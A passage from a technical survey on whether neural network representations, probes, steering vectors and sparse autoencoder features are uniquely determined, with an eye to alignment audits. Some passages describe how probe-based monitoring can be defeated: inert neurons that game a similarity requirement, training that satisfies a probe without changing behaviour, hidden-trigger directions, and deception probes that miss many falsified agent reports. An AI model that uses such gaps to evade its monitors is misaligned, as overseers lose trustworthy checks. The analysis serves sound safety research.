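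They then prove that every symmetry in their catalogue, from rescaling to splitting and cancelling neurons, acts on the hidden activations through just three operations and their inverses:

- *Scaling* multiplies a neuron's activations by α, which multiplies its term in the sum by α².
- *Duplicating* replaces a neuron with k copies that share its outgoing weights, which multiplies its term by k.
- *Adding* brings in neurons that have no effect on the output, either because their outgoing weights are zero or because their contributions cancel. Each one contributes a new term.

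The Gram matrix therefore splits into an *essential* part, from neurons that the function requires, and an *auxiliary* part, from neurons that have no net effect. In tanh networks, every feature of the smallest equivalent network also appears, up to scale, in every larger equivalent network. The guarantee is weaker for ReLU networks, where only the boundary at which each unit switches on is certain to be preserved. Because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, a unit can be replaced by its mirror image if other units supply the missing z.

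The auxiliary part can outweigh the essential one. If the two-unit network gains a third unit that computes ReLU(100·x1 + 100·x2) and has an outgoing weight of zero, no later computation uses the new unit. But the inner product of A and B rises from 0 to 10,000, and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9999.

To show both effects in trained networks, Theiss and colleagues used gradient descent to train small ReLU networks on XOR, which tests whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six two-neuron solutions, which form two families that compute different functions. Gram matrices of networks from different families were nearly uncorrelated. They then enlarged the networks without changing their functions. Afterwards, some networks that computed exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices, and some that computed different functions had highly correlated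 ones. In one case, adding a single neuron from the opposite family, duplicated and scaled up, made a network's Gram matrix more similar to that family's.

Wider networks have more of this freedom. For ReLU-like networks, the range of possible similarity scores to a fixed reference grows with width up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. If the inputs have many dimensions, as images do, a network can compute any function and still have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference. For 100 probe images, 4,949 neurons more than the minimum are enough.

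These theorems describe which networks exist, not which ones training finds. They cover only networks with one hidden layer and a list of symmetries that may be incomplete. But they rule out one kind of internal alignment target. Suppose a regulator requires a new model's Gram matrix on a set of harmful prompts to resemble that of an approved model. A developer could meet the requirement by adding neurons that don't affect the output, and an honest developer could fail it because of how the weights happen to be scaled.

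### Choosing the smallest weights

The ambiguity goes away if we compare only the version of each network that minimises the sum of all its squared weights and biases, which is the version Theiss and colleagues consider.

If a ReLU unit's incoming weights have length u and its outgoing weights have length v, rescaling the unit changes u and v but not their product, and u² + v² is smallest when u = v. In the two-unit network, the x1 unit has u = 1 and v = 2, so setting both to √2 minimizes the sum, lowering it from 5 to 4. For the x2 unit, both lengths become √3. The inner products are then 0 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. The function also weights the two features by 2 and 3, so this Gram matrix does reflect what the network computes.

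Minimising the weights also removes the auxiliary neurons, because they add to the weights without contributing to the output. A unit can still be split into copies, but this no longer affects the Gram matrix. A ReLU unit could still share its role with its mirror image, but a further condition on the weights, which all six XOR solutions meet, rules this out. Every minimal version then has the same Gram matrix, whatever its width.

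The theorem does not address whether ordinary training ends up near this minimum. Weight decay pushes in that direction, and Kim's measurements of public models, whose paired attention matrices were already close to balanced, are consistent with this. But balance between two matrices doesn't show that a model has no useless parts. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found two attention heads in a small transformer that could each be removed with a rise in loss of less than 0.0001, yet their output matrices were about as large as those of heads that mattered. Weight decay in that run was so weak that it could have shrunk an unused weight by less than 2% over the whole of training. Stronger decay might have removed the heads, but an auditor can't assume that training has removed such heads from a given model.

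An auditor could instead compute the minimal version after training. This is easy for the scale of a ReLU unit but harder for groups of neurons that only approximately cancel each other, since removing them would change the function slightly.

### Identical outputs and the last layer

For the last layer of a language model, identical behaviour guarantees much more. Let f(x) be the final vector that the model computes for a text x, and let g(y) be the output vector for a token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved in 2021 that if two such models assign the same probabilities to every token after every text, an invertible matrix M connects their final vectors:

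f(x) = M f′(x) for every text x.

The theorem requires both models' vectors to have the same number of dimensions, d. At least one model must also have *diversity*, meaning that its final vectors span all d dimensions and so do the differences between its output vectors. Nielsen and colleagues point out that the condition on output vectors is easy to meet in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

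To prove this, we fix one token y₀. The log of the probability ratio between y and y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), which must be the same in both models. We choose d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. We build L′ from the same tokens in the other model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). By diversity, L has an inverse, so f(x) = Mf′(x) with M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

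This argument doesn't depend on how the models compute their final vectors, so the models may have different architectures and numbers of layers. M can be any invertible matrix, so lengths, angles and Gram matrices may differ between the models even though CCA gives a perfect score.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop both requirements. Without diversity, the final vectors may have components that don't affect the output. Two models with identical outputs then agree, up to a linear map, only on the part that does affect it, and the rest can differ in any way. The shared part has the same dimension in every model with those outputs, even if the models' final vectors have different dimensions.

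This result determines which linear properties equivalent models must share. Suppose we can use a linear function to read from a model's final vector for a text how the model would answer if somebody appended the question "Is the text written in English?". If that property lies in the part of the vector that affects the output, every model with the same output probabilities has it. Otherwise, one model can have it while another lacks it. Researchers often plot whole word vectors and find that the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues point out that this is puzzling, because identical outputs guarantee such parallels only within the shared part. Something else about training or architecture seems to keep the unconstrained part small.

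The theorem covers only the last layer, but researchers usually apply probes and steering vectors to earlier ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) covers the layers in between. If two networks have the same outputs, and the layers after the one we examine roughly preserve small distances, then the activations in that layer agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Here 1 + L is the largest factor by which the later layers stretch or shrink distances locally. The square root is 0.14 for a factor of 1.01, 0.46 for a factor of 1.1, and 1.73 for a factor of 2.

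That condition is demanding for a language model, because its later layers have to discard many differences between texts that have the same next token. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is difficult to test, although several popular training techniques push networks towards it. They prove that, when it holds, independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions, can determine the unknown rotation except for the order and signs of the coordinates.

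### Nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly the same outputs need not have nearly the same final representations, when closeness of outputs is measured in the usual way, by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are identical. Training by next-token prediction amounts to reducing it.

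In their construction, each token has an output vector pointing in its own direction, and each text's final vector lies closest to the vector of the token that should follow it. A second model swaps the directions among the tokens and moves the texts' vectors to match. Each text's vector is still closest to that of its correct token, but its other neighbours have changed. If the output vectors are long, both models give the correct token almost all the probability, and the wrong tokens share so little that the divergence between the models barely depends on which tokens are neighbours.

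| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence falls almost to zero while the final representations stay unrelated.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers that they trained on the same data from different random seeds. Images of trucks lay between those of cars and ships in one model, and between those of cars and horses in the other. The models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the models did not give similar probabilities (the divergence between them was about 1.1) and their final layer had only two dimensions, which leaves each class with very few neighbours. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks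 had more similar outputs and representations.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restores the guarantee with a stricter measure of closeness, which compares the models' logits instead of their probabilities. This distance reflects differences on wrong tokens even when their probabilities are tiny, because a change from one in a million to one in a billion is large on a logarithmic scale. The paper proves that a small enough logit distance implies a high canonical correlation between the models' representations. A small KL divergence also limits the squared logit distance if every token has probability at least τ, but only up to a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 0.00002, so the factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 then limits the squared logit distance only to about 2,300, which is too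 loose to be useful in practice.

The choice between matching logits and minimising KL divergence matters for *distillation*, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues distilled an image model both ways. The logit-matching student kept more of the concepts that a linear probe could detect in the teacher. In the KL student, several of these concepts were no longer linearly separable, and probe accuracy was extremely low. So a developer who has verified a large model with probes can't assume that a distilled copy will pass the same checks, however well it imitates the original's answers.

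### Do training runs differ by a rotation?

These results leave open how representations compare across ordinary language models that differ only in their random seed. McCann argues that the residual streams of such models differ by a rotation, which a Procrustes fit on a single batch of text can find. The evidence comes from nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters, and several versions of a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that McCann trained to track nested brackets.

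In the main test, McCann trained an SAE on one version of a model and used it to reconstruct the activations of another. The score is *explained variance*, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse. McCann also measured whether each feature fired on the same tokens in both versions.

| | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
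| Explained variance, no adjustment | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of firing, no adjustment | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of firing, after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The bracket models in the table shared their input and output weights. Another group, which shared no weights, had almost the same explained variance after rotation (0.965 to 0.987).

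The recovery in explained variance is weak evidence that the features correspond. When McCann fed the bracket model's SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, the SAE still explained between 0.94 and 0.98 of the variance. A rotation could therefore reach a high score by aligning only the directions of largest variance, without matching any concepts. The firing correlations are a better test. They rise after rotation, which would be hard to explain if the versions had nothing in common. But on Pythia they stay below 0.5 on average, so the rotation leaves much of the difference between versions unexplained.

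McCann makes a further claim, that the rotations are uniformly random. If so, the coordinates of one version give no hint of the coordinates of another. The average distance of the fitted rotations from the identity was 31.99 for Pythia, and the expected value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2·512) = 32. However, the squared distance equals 2·512 minus twice the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, so any rotation whose diagonal sums to about zero gives the same number. McCann also compared the angles of the matrices' eigenvalues with those of random rotations and found no difference. That test can't establish randomness either. A matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place has almost perfectly evenly spread angles, and nothing about it is random. (McCann did check separately that the fitted rotations are not close to a reordering of the coordinates.)

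One of McCann's own measurements is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate SAE on each version of Pythia. An SAE's decoder holds the directions it uses to rebuild the model's activations. For each decoder direction in one SAE, McCann found the most similar one in the other, without applying any rotation. At the intermediate layers, these best matches had an average cosine similarity between 0.91 and 0.93.

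If a random rotation separated the two versions, that number should be far lower. The cosine between two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions is typically about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04. With 4,096 candidates, the best match would average about 0.16. An SAE would need more than 10¹⁸⁰ features to contain a match of 0.9 for every direction by luck.

An SAE's decoder has to rebuild the activations in the same coordinates in which its encoder reads them, so if the activations rotate, the decoder's directions must rotate with them. McCann's explanation, that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, therefore can't be right as it stands. A match of 0.9 between different models is even more surprising because two SAEs can disagree even when trained on the same model. The SAEs' training may explain the match. If both started from the same random weights, directions that hardly moved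 during training would match regardless of what the models had learned. Starting the SAEs from different random weights would test this.

The outlier coordinates that McClendon and colleagues found in three versions of Pythia-410m are also evidence against a uniformly random rotation, which would spread an outlier from one version over all the coordinates of the next. If the outliers have the same role in every version, the true correspondence must map at least some axes to other axes. McCann's tests average over all 512 dimensions, so a few exceptions would hardly affect their results.

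McCann writes in the abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors as well as SAEs, but the experiments tested the vectors only without rotating them. In the bracket models with shared output weights, a vector that shifts the model's count of open brackets worked equally well in all versions, and another needed about four times the dose. A third harmed other versions at a dose that had no effect on the version it came from. In Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers disturbed the outputs of other versions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the version they came from. These results show that unadjusted vectors are unsafe to reuse. Rotating them may help, but this is still a prediction, and McCann lists it as one in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the work.

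Even a very good fit can miss the direction an auditor cares about. A Procrustes fit minimises total error, so directions with large variance dominate it. If a refusal direction carries 0.1% of the variance, the rotation could get it completely wrong and still explain 99.9% of the remaining variance. Alignment also doesn't make the models' components interchangeable. After McCann aligned the bracket models as closely as possible, the effects of removing each component in one version correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in another, although their outputs were almost identical.

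The largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, and McCann asks other researchers to repeat the fit on models with more than 10 billion parameters and to scrutinise the claim of uniform randomness. Some related work supports the weaker idea that simple maps connect separate models. McCann reports that Alan Chen and colleagues (2025) learned linear maps with a shift between the residual streams of language models of different sizes. They used these maps to transfer SAEs from small models to large ones, and starting from the transferred SAEs reduced the compute needed for further training.

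## What do probes and steering vectors identify?

McCann's steering vectors could not be reused in other versions of a model without adjustment. An exact rewriting is an easier case because we know how it changes the activations. We can therefore work out how a probe or steering vector must change with them, though the rule for probes differs from the rule for steering vectors.

### How probes and steering vectors change

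A linear probe gives an activation vector h the score wᵀh + b, which is another way of writing w·h + b. Suppose a rewriting changes every h to Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. We want new weights w′ that give each text its old score, so w′ᵀAh must equal wᵀh for every h. This means that Aᵀw′ = w, and therefore

w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w,

often written A⁻ᵀw. The adjusted probe flags exactly the same texts as before, although its list of weights is different.

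To steer a model, researchers replace h with h + v. In the new coordinates, this sum is A(h + v) = Ah + Av, so the steering vector becomes Av. The table shows both rules for A = diag(1, 10), the matrix that multiplies the second coordinate by 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (2, 3) | (2, 30) |
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Score w·h | 5 | 5 |
| Steering vector v | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
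| Change in score from adding v | 2 | 2 |

If we kept the old weights, the score would be 32 instead of 5. The last row shows that the effect of a steering vector on a probe's score is also invariant.

In this example, the probe and the steering vector are both (1, 1) in the old coordinates but differ in the new ones. Researchers nevertheless often use a probe's weights as a steering vector, since both are lists of the same length. Doing so in the new coordinates would add (1, 0.1), which is equivalent to adding (1, 0.01) in the old ones instead of (1, 1). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors gives consistent results under every invertible A, unless it uses extra information such as a chosen inner product. Using a probe's weights for steering is safe if A is a rotation, because then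 (Aᵀ)⁻¹ = A and both change in the same way.

### How the fitting method matters

An auditor might train a new probe on the rewritten model instead of converting the old one. If the training only tries to get the scores right, the two methods agree. Any set of scores that some probe could produce before the rewriting is still available afterwards, so the best set is the same. (This assumes that the data determine a single best probe, which they can't do if there are fewer examples than coordinates.)

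Most researchers also penalize large weights, which can break the agreement. An *L2 penalty* adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Rotations preserve this sum, but the change in the table reduces it from 2 to 1.01. The second coordinate now needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so a newly trained probe relies on it more.

For a probe fitted by least squares, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give the weight for each principal direction of the activations as

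c/(σ² + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² its variance and n the number of examples. If c, σ² and λ/n are all 1, the weight is 0.5. Multiplying the activations along this direction by 10 raises c to 10 and σ² to 100, so the new weight is 10/101, or about 0.099. Since the activations are ten times larger, this has the same effect as a weight of 0.99 in the old coordinates. The retrained probe therefore relies on this direction about twice as much as the original did.

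A sparsity penalty, or *L1 penalty*, adds up the absolute values of the weights, and even a rotation can change this sum. If we rotate the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the sum rises from 1 to 1.41. SAEs instead apply a sparsity penalty to their feature activations, which stay the same if we rotate the residual stream and the SAE together.

The table shows whether refitting after a rewriting gives the same result as converting the original vector by the rules above.

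| Method | After a rotation | After rescaling single coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with no penalty | Same | Same |
| Probe with an L2 penalty | Same | Different |
| Probe with an L2 penalty, on coordinates divided by their standard deviations | Different | Same |
| Probe with an L1 penalty | Different | Different |
| Steering vector from the difference between two average activations | Same | Same |
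| Steering vector from the first principal component | Same | Different |

The regularization penalty affects which features a probe relies on, even when the model is unchanged. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes to the language model Gemma-2-9B to distinguish true statements from false ones, using no penalty and three strengths of L2 penalty. Training accuracy was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case. They then compared the 30 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with the most weight in each probe. Of the features on either the no-penalty list or the strongest-penalty list, only 7% were on both. Saying that "the truth probe relies on these features" is therefore incomplete without specifying the penalty.

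### Cosine similarity

Researchers often compare directions by their *cosine similarity*, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. An auditor might use it to argue that a model represents deception and sarcasm separately.

Rotations preserve cosines, but other maps may not. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If they are probes, the same map A = diag(1, 10) turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which look almost identical, with a cosine of 0.995. If they are steering vectors, they become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine drops to 0.10, so they look almost unrelated.

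Whether this can happen without changing the model's output depends on where researchers measure the activations. It can inside an attention head, even with RoPE, because a rewriting can still multiply one pair of key coordinates by 10 without changing the others. Cosines between keys are therefore arbitrary. Yao and colleagues point out that this affects KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosine similarity of their keys. Two models that compute the same function could discard different tokens and then behave differently.

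They suggest comparing two keys k₁ and k₂ by the average of (q·k₁ − q·k₂)² over the queries q the model actually produces. This is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Attention scores don't depend on a head's coordinates, so neither does this distance.

The only symmetries of the residual stream in a model with RMSNorm are rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. This excludes diag(1, 10), so cosines between stream directions pass the rewriting test. But if researchers read the activations just after the model applies its normalization gains, folding the gains rescales each coordinate and changes the cosines. Cosines can also fail the retraining test, since two models with identical outputs may have final vectors that differ by any invertible matrix.

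A simple alternative for two probes is to correlate their scores over a set of texts. A rewriting doesn't change the scores, so it doesn't change the correlation either. In the example, if the two coordinates of h are independent and have equal variance before the rewriting, the correlation is 0.71 both before and after. The result depends on the texts, but an auditor can publish the texts with the result.

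### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed an inner product for a language model's last layer that also doesn't depend on coordinates. Each token's output vector acts as a probe on the final vector, since their dot product is the token's score. The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" is therefore a probe for gender.

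Let C be the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The *causal inner product* of two such probes u and w is

uᵀC⁻¹w.

If the final vectors are multiplied by A, the probes are multiplied by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ and C becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹CA⁻¹. These changes cancel, so the result stays the same. C also links probes to steering vectors. For any probe u, the vector C⁻¹u becomes AC⁻¹u, so it changes the same way a steering vector does.

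Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary separately, such as a word's language and its gender, to be at right angles. They assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one such concept helps little in predicting the other. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. The formula above is the simplest member of that family, and they say they have no principle for choosing within it.

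They tested it on 27 concepts in a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For all but one, pairs of words that differ in the concept pointed in roughly the same direction. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, except for related ones such as different verb forms. When they added the steering vector for "male to female" to the final vector for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. In the same kind of test, the steering vector did not change the choice between "King" and "king".

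*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) objects that this inner product makes almost everything look orthogonal. Multiplying by C⁻¹ evens out the spread of the output vectors in all directions, and unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. In the paper's tests on the follow-up work about hierarchies of concepts, words for joy were nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, although we would expect opposites to have a negative inner product. Categories made of random words ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") and untrained output vectors showed the same pattern.

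The objection weakens the evidence from right angles, but the inner product is still independent of coordinates, because that follows from the algebra. The steering experiment doesn't answer the objection. Token scores are linear in the final vector, so adding C⁻¹u changes the difference between the "King" and "king" scores by exactly the causal inner product of u and the capitalization probe. The experiment therefore only confirms again that this product is close to zero.

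Other evidence on which inner product to use is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that features learned from a model's output vectors had no coherent meaning without the correction by C. But *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows in a simplified model that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, although the training objective doesn't require this.

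The main limitations of Park and colleagues' work for alignment are that it doesn't cover the intermediate layers, where researchers usually place probes, and that its definition needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept. Golechha and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy with such pairs.

### Can different vectors steer a model in the same way?

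Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector, even for a single unmodified model. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activations in one layer. For small changes, adding a vector v to those activations shifts the scores by about Jv. Adding v + v₀ shifts them by about the same amount if v₀ is in the *null space* of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0. For example, if the outputs do not depend on the third of three coordinates, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) steer identically.

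The argument is correct if J has a nontrivial null space that is the same for every prompt. A language model need not have one, because its vocabulary has many more entries than its activation vectors have dimensions, so J can have full rank. The question is then whether real models have many directions that barely affect their outputs.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used the average difference in middle-layer activations as the steering vector v. They then added a random vector at right angles to v and used classifiers to score the trait in texts the model wrote with and without this addition. They compared the scores using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated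 values below 0.2 as negligible. The mean was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 100 independent texts per condition, noise alone would give about 0.11, so the test found essentially no difference.

This would be surprising only if the added vectors were large relative to v. The random vectors had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding such a vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees and lengthen it by half a percent. Almost any steering method would pass that test, whether or not the model has a null space.

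In a separate test, the added vector was as long as v, and the comparison used the model's output scores directly. The table shows how far the scores moved, as a range across the five traits.

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with v, compared with no steering | 88 to 206 | 44 to 113 |
| Adding a perpendicular vector to v | 62 to 121 | 41 to 118 |
| Second row divided by first, trait by trait | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.85 to 1.05 |

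In Qwen, the supposedly invisible vector moved the outputs about as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that it moved them less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are unrelated, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares. For formality in Qwen, this predicts √(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 60, and the measured value was 58. The same calculation comes within 15% of all ten measurements, so the comparison is not evidence that perpendicular directions are special.

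A further experiment compared v with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the trait scores never differed by more than 0.25 on Cohen's scale. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the difference was 0.19. The minus sign means little because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. A bigger problem is that the paper gives no effect size for steering compared with no steering, although it plots trait scores from zero steering upwards and says that steering shifted behaviour reliably. Without that effect size, the small difference for sentiment could mean that both vectors steered equally well or that both barely steered.

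When the type of prompt was varied, the difference between v and the perturbed vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which goes against the claim of equivalence. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's d divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should usually make it smaller.

Their estimate of the size of the null space has a different weakness. They count the directions along which activations vary over 200 prompts, which gives 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and treat the rest as having no effect on the output. The count could never have exceeded 199, because 200 vectors vary in at most 199 directions around their average. A direction along which activations don't vary over 200 ordinary prompts may still have a large effect, for instance if a hidden trigger activates it. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions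 they treat as having no effect match the null space of J.

If v₀ is a true null direction, meaning that Jv₀ = 0 for all relevant prompts, then v and v + v₀ are equivalent interventions, and a developer who only wants to control the model can use either. The evidence identifies the effect Jv, or equivalently the whole family of vectors that share it. The ambiguity matters when someone interprets the coordinates of v or compares v with a probe. Adding v₀ changes a probe's score by w·v₀, which can be large even though the output stays the same. Training could therefore satisfy a probe without changing the model's behaviour.

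Probes have a similar ambiguity, but it depends on the data instead of the model. If the activations never vary along some direction, we can add any multiple of that direction to the probe's weights w and adjust its bias b without changing any predictions.

### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe's scores pass the rewriting test perfectly, but this doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues caution that the probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, that later layers may not use the information, and that a flexible probe may fit noise.

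John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed the last of these in 2019 with *control tasks*. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels is memorizing words, so its success on a real property such as part of speech is weak evidence about the model. But a probe can pass this test and still detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Tiwari and colleagues credit Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) with making the distinction between detection and use explicit, by removing the information that a probe detects and finding that the probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the model relies on it.

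Recent probes for deception can be very accurate. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes separated politically motivated falsehoods from true answers with a score of at least 98% in all but the smallest model, where 50% is guessing. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents reached 97.9%. However, that probe used GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while it processed transcripts written by another model, Gemini. The probe can't have measured Gemini's internal state, so everything it detected was available from the text. It also missed many falsified runs despite its high score. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of them, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

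Deception probes may not all detect the same thing. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions used to create the training data accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. Matching probes to particular types of deception could improve performance by 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.032 for a single universal probe. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), published deception probes often raised false alarms on honest text that looks deceptive, such as harmless sarcasm.

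Experiments that change activations show that what a probe detects can differ greatly from what the model uses. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to Llama 2's activations to predict the birth years of 8,000 people. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's prediction of the decade of birth changed to match. For comparison, they trained a direction specifically to succeed at such swaps.

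| Direction | Error when reading the year | Error after the swap | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Probe with the best L2 penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Direction trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probe with no penalty was the most accurate on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The formula for the weights explains why. Suppose a direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001 with the target. With no penalty, its weight is 10, compared with 1 for a useful direction whose variance and covariance are both 1. With a penalty of λ/n = 1, the weights fall to 0.001 and 0.5, respectively.

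Testing on new people would have revealed this probe's flaw, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Testing on new data would not have revealed the flaw in a second experiment, which used a small transformer that tracks the state of a simple random process. There the probe with no penalty was still about ten times as accurate on new data as the best penalized one, but steering with it had almost no effect.

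Part of the failure may come from using a probe's weights, w, as a direction of change, which Yao and colleagues warn about. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, Σw changes under a rewriting in the same way as a steering vector. Without a penalty, Σw is the covariance between the activations and the target, and a very strong L2 penalty turns the probe towards this same direction. The penalty may therefore help partly by making the probe more like a steering vector. This can't be the whole explanation, because an intermediate penalty worked best. The benefit also depends on the coordinates, since rescaling a ReLU unit changes which directions have low variance and therefore which ones the penalty suppresses.

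In studies closer to alignment, removing the direction found by a weak probe often has no effect on the model's behavior. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined directions that predict whether a model will give up its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, although the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while removing the direction of the false answer's token restored it in 11.

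High accuracy isn't sufficient either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe that made no errors, yet small amounts of steering along its direction had no effect. Without steering, the model never answered truthfully in that setting, so the test could only have detected an improvement.

The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied in most detail is a more favourable case. They instructed Gemma to answer factual questions deceptively and used a published truth direction, which separated true from false statements with a score of 98%. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's True or False answers, so the model does use it. They then removed groups of 16 SAE features:

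- Features that both aligned with the probe and strongly affected the model's answer changed 12.1% of answers.
- The features most closely aligned with the probe changed 6.1%.
- Random features changed 0.8%.

Alignment with the probe therefore poorly predicted which features mattered. Features chosen by their contribution to the probe's score, which also depends on how active they are, changed 17.6%.

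The model uses this direction, but the direction may not control honesty. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features shared by the probe and the model changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model became more inclined to answer "False" whether or not the statement was true, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

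## Are sparse features reproducible?

Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe into SAE features, treating those features as meaningful parts of the model's activations. An SAE learns its directions without anyone naming a property in advance, so its features may be units the model itself uses. If they are, training a new SAE on the same model should recover them.

### The objective under rotation

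In symbols, an SAE turns an activation vector h into feature activations z, and z into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(Eh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c.

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and allows no negative ones. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·S(z),

where S penalises solutions with many active features. The original SAEs use ReLU for σ and the sum of the activations for S, which is an L1 penalty. Newer *TopK* SAEs keep only the k largest entries of z and need no penalty. Developers usually fix the length of each column of D at 1, because the SAE could otherwise reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking z and stretching D.

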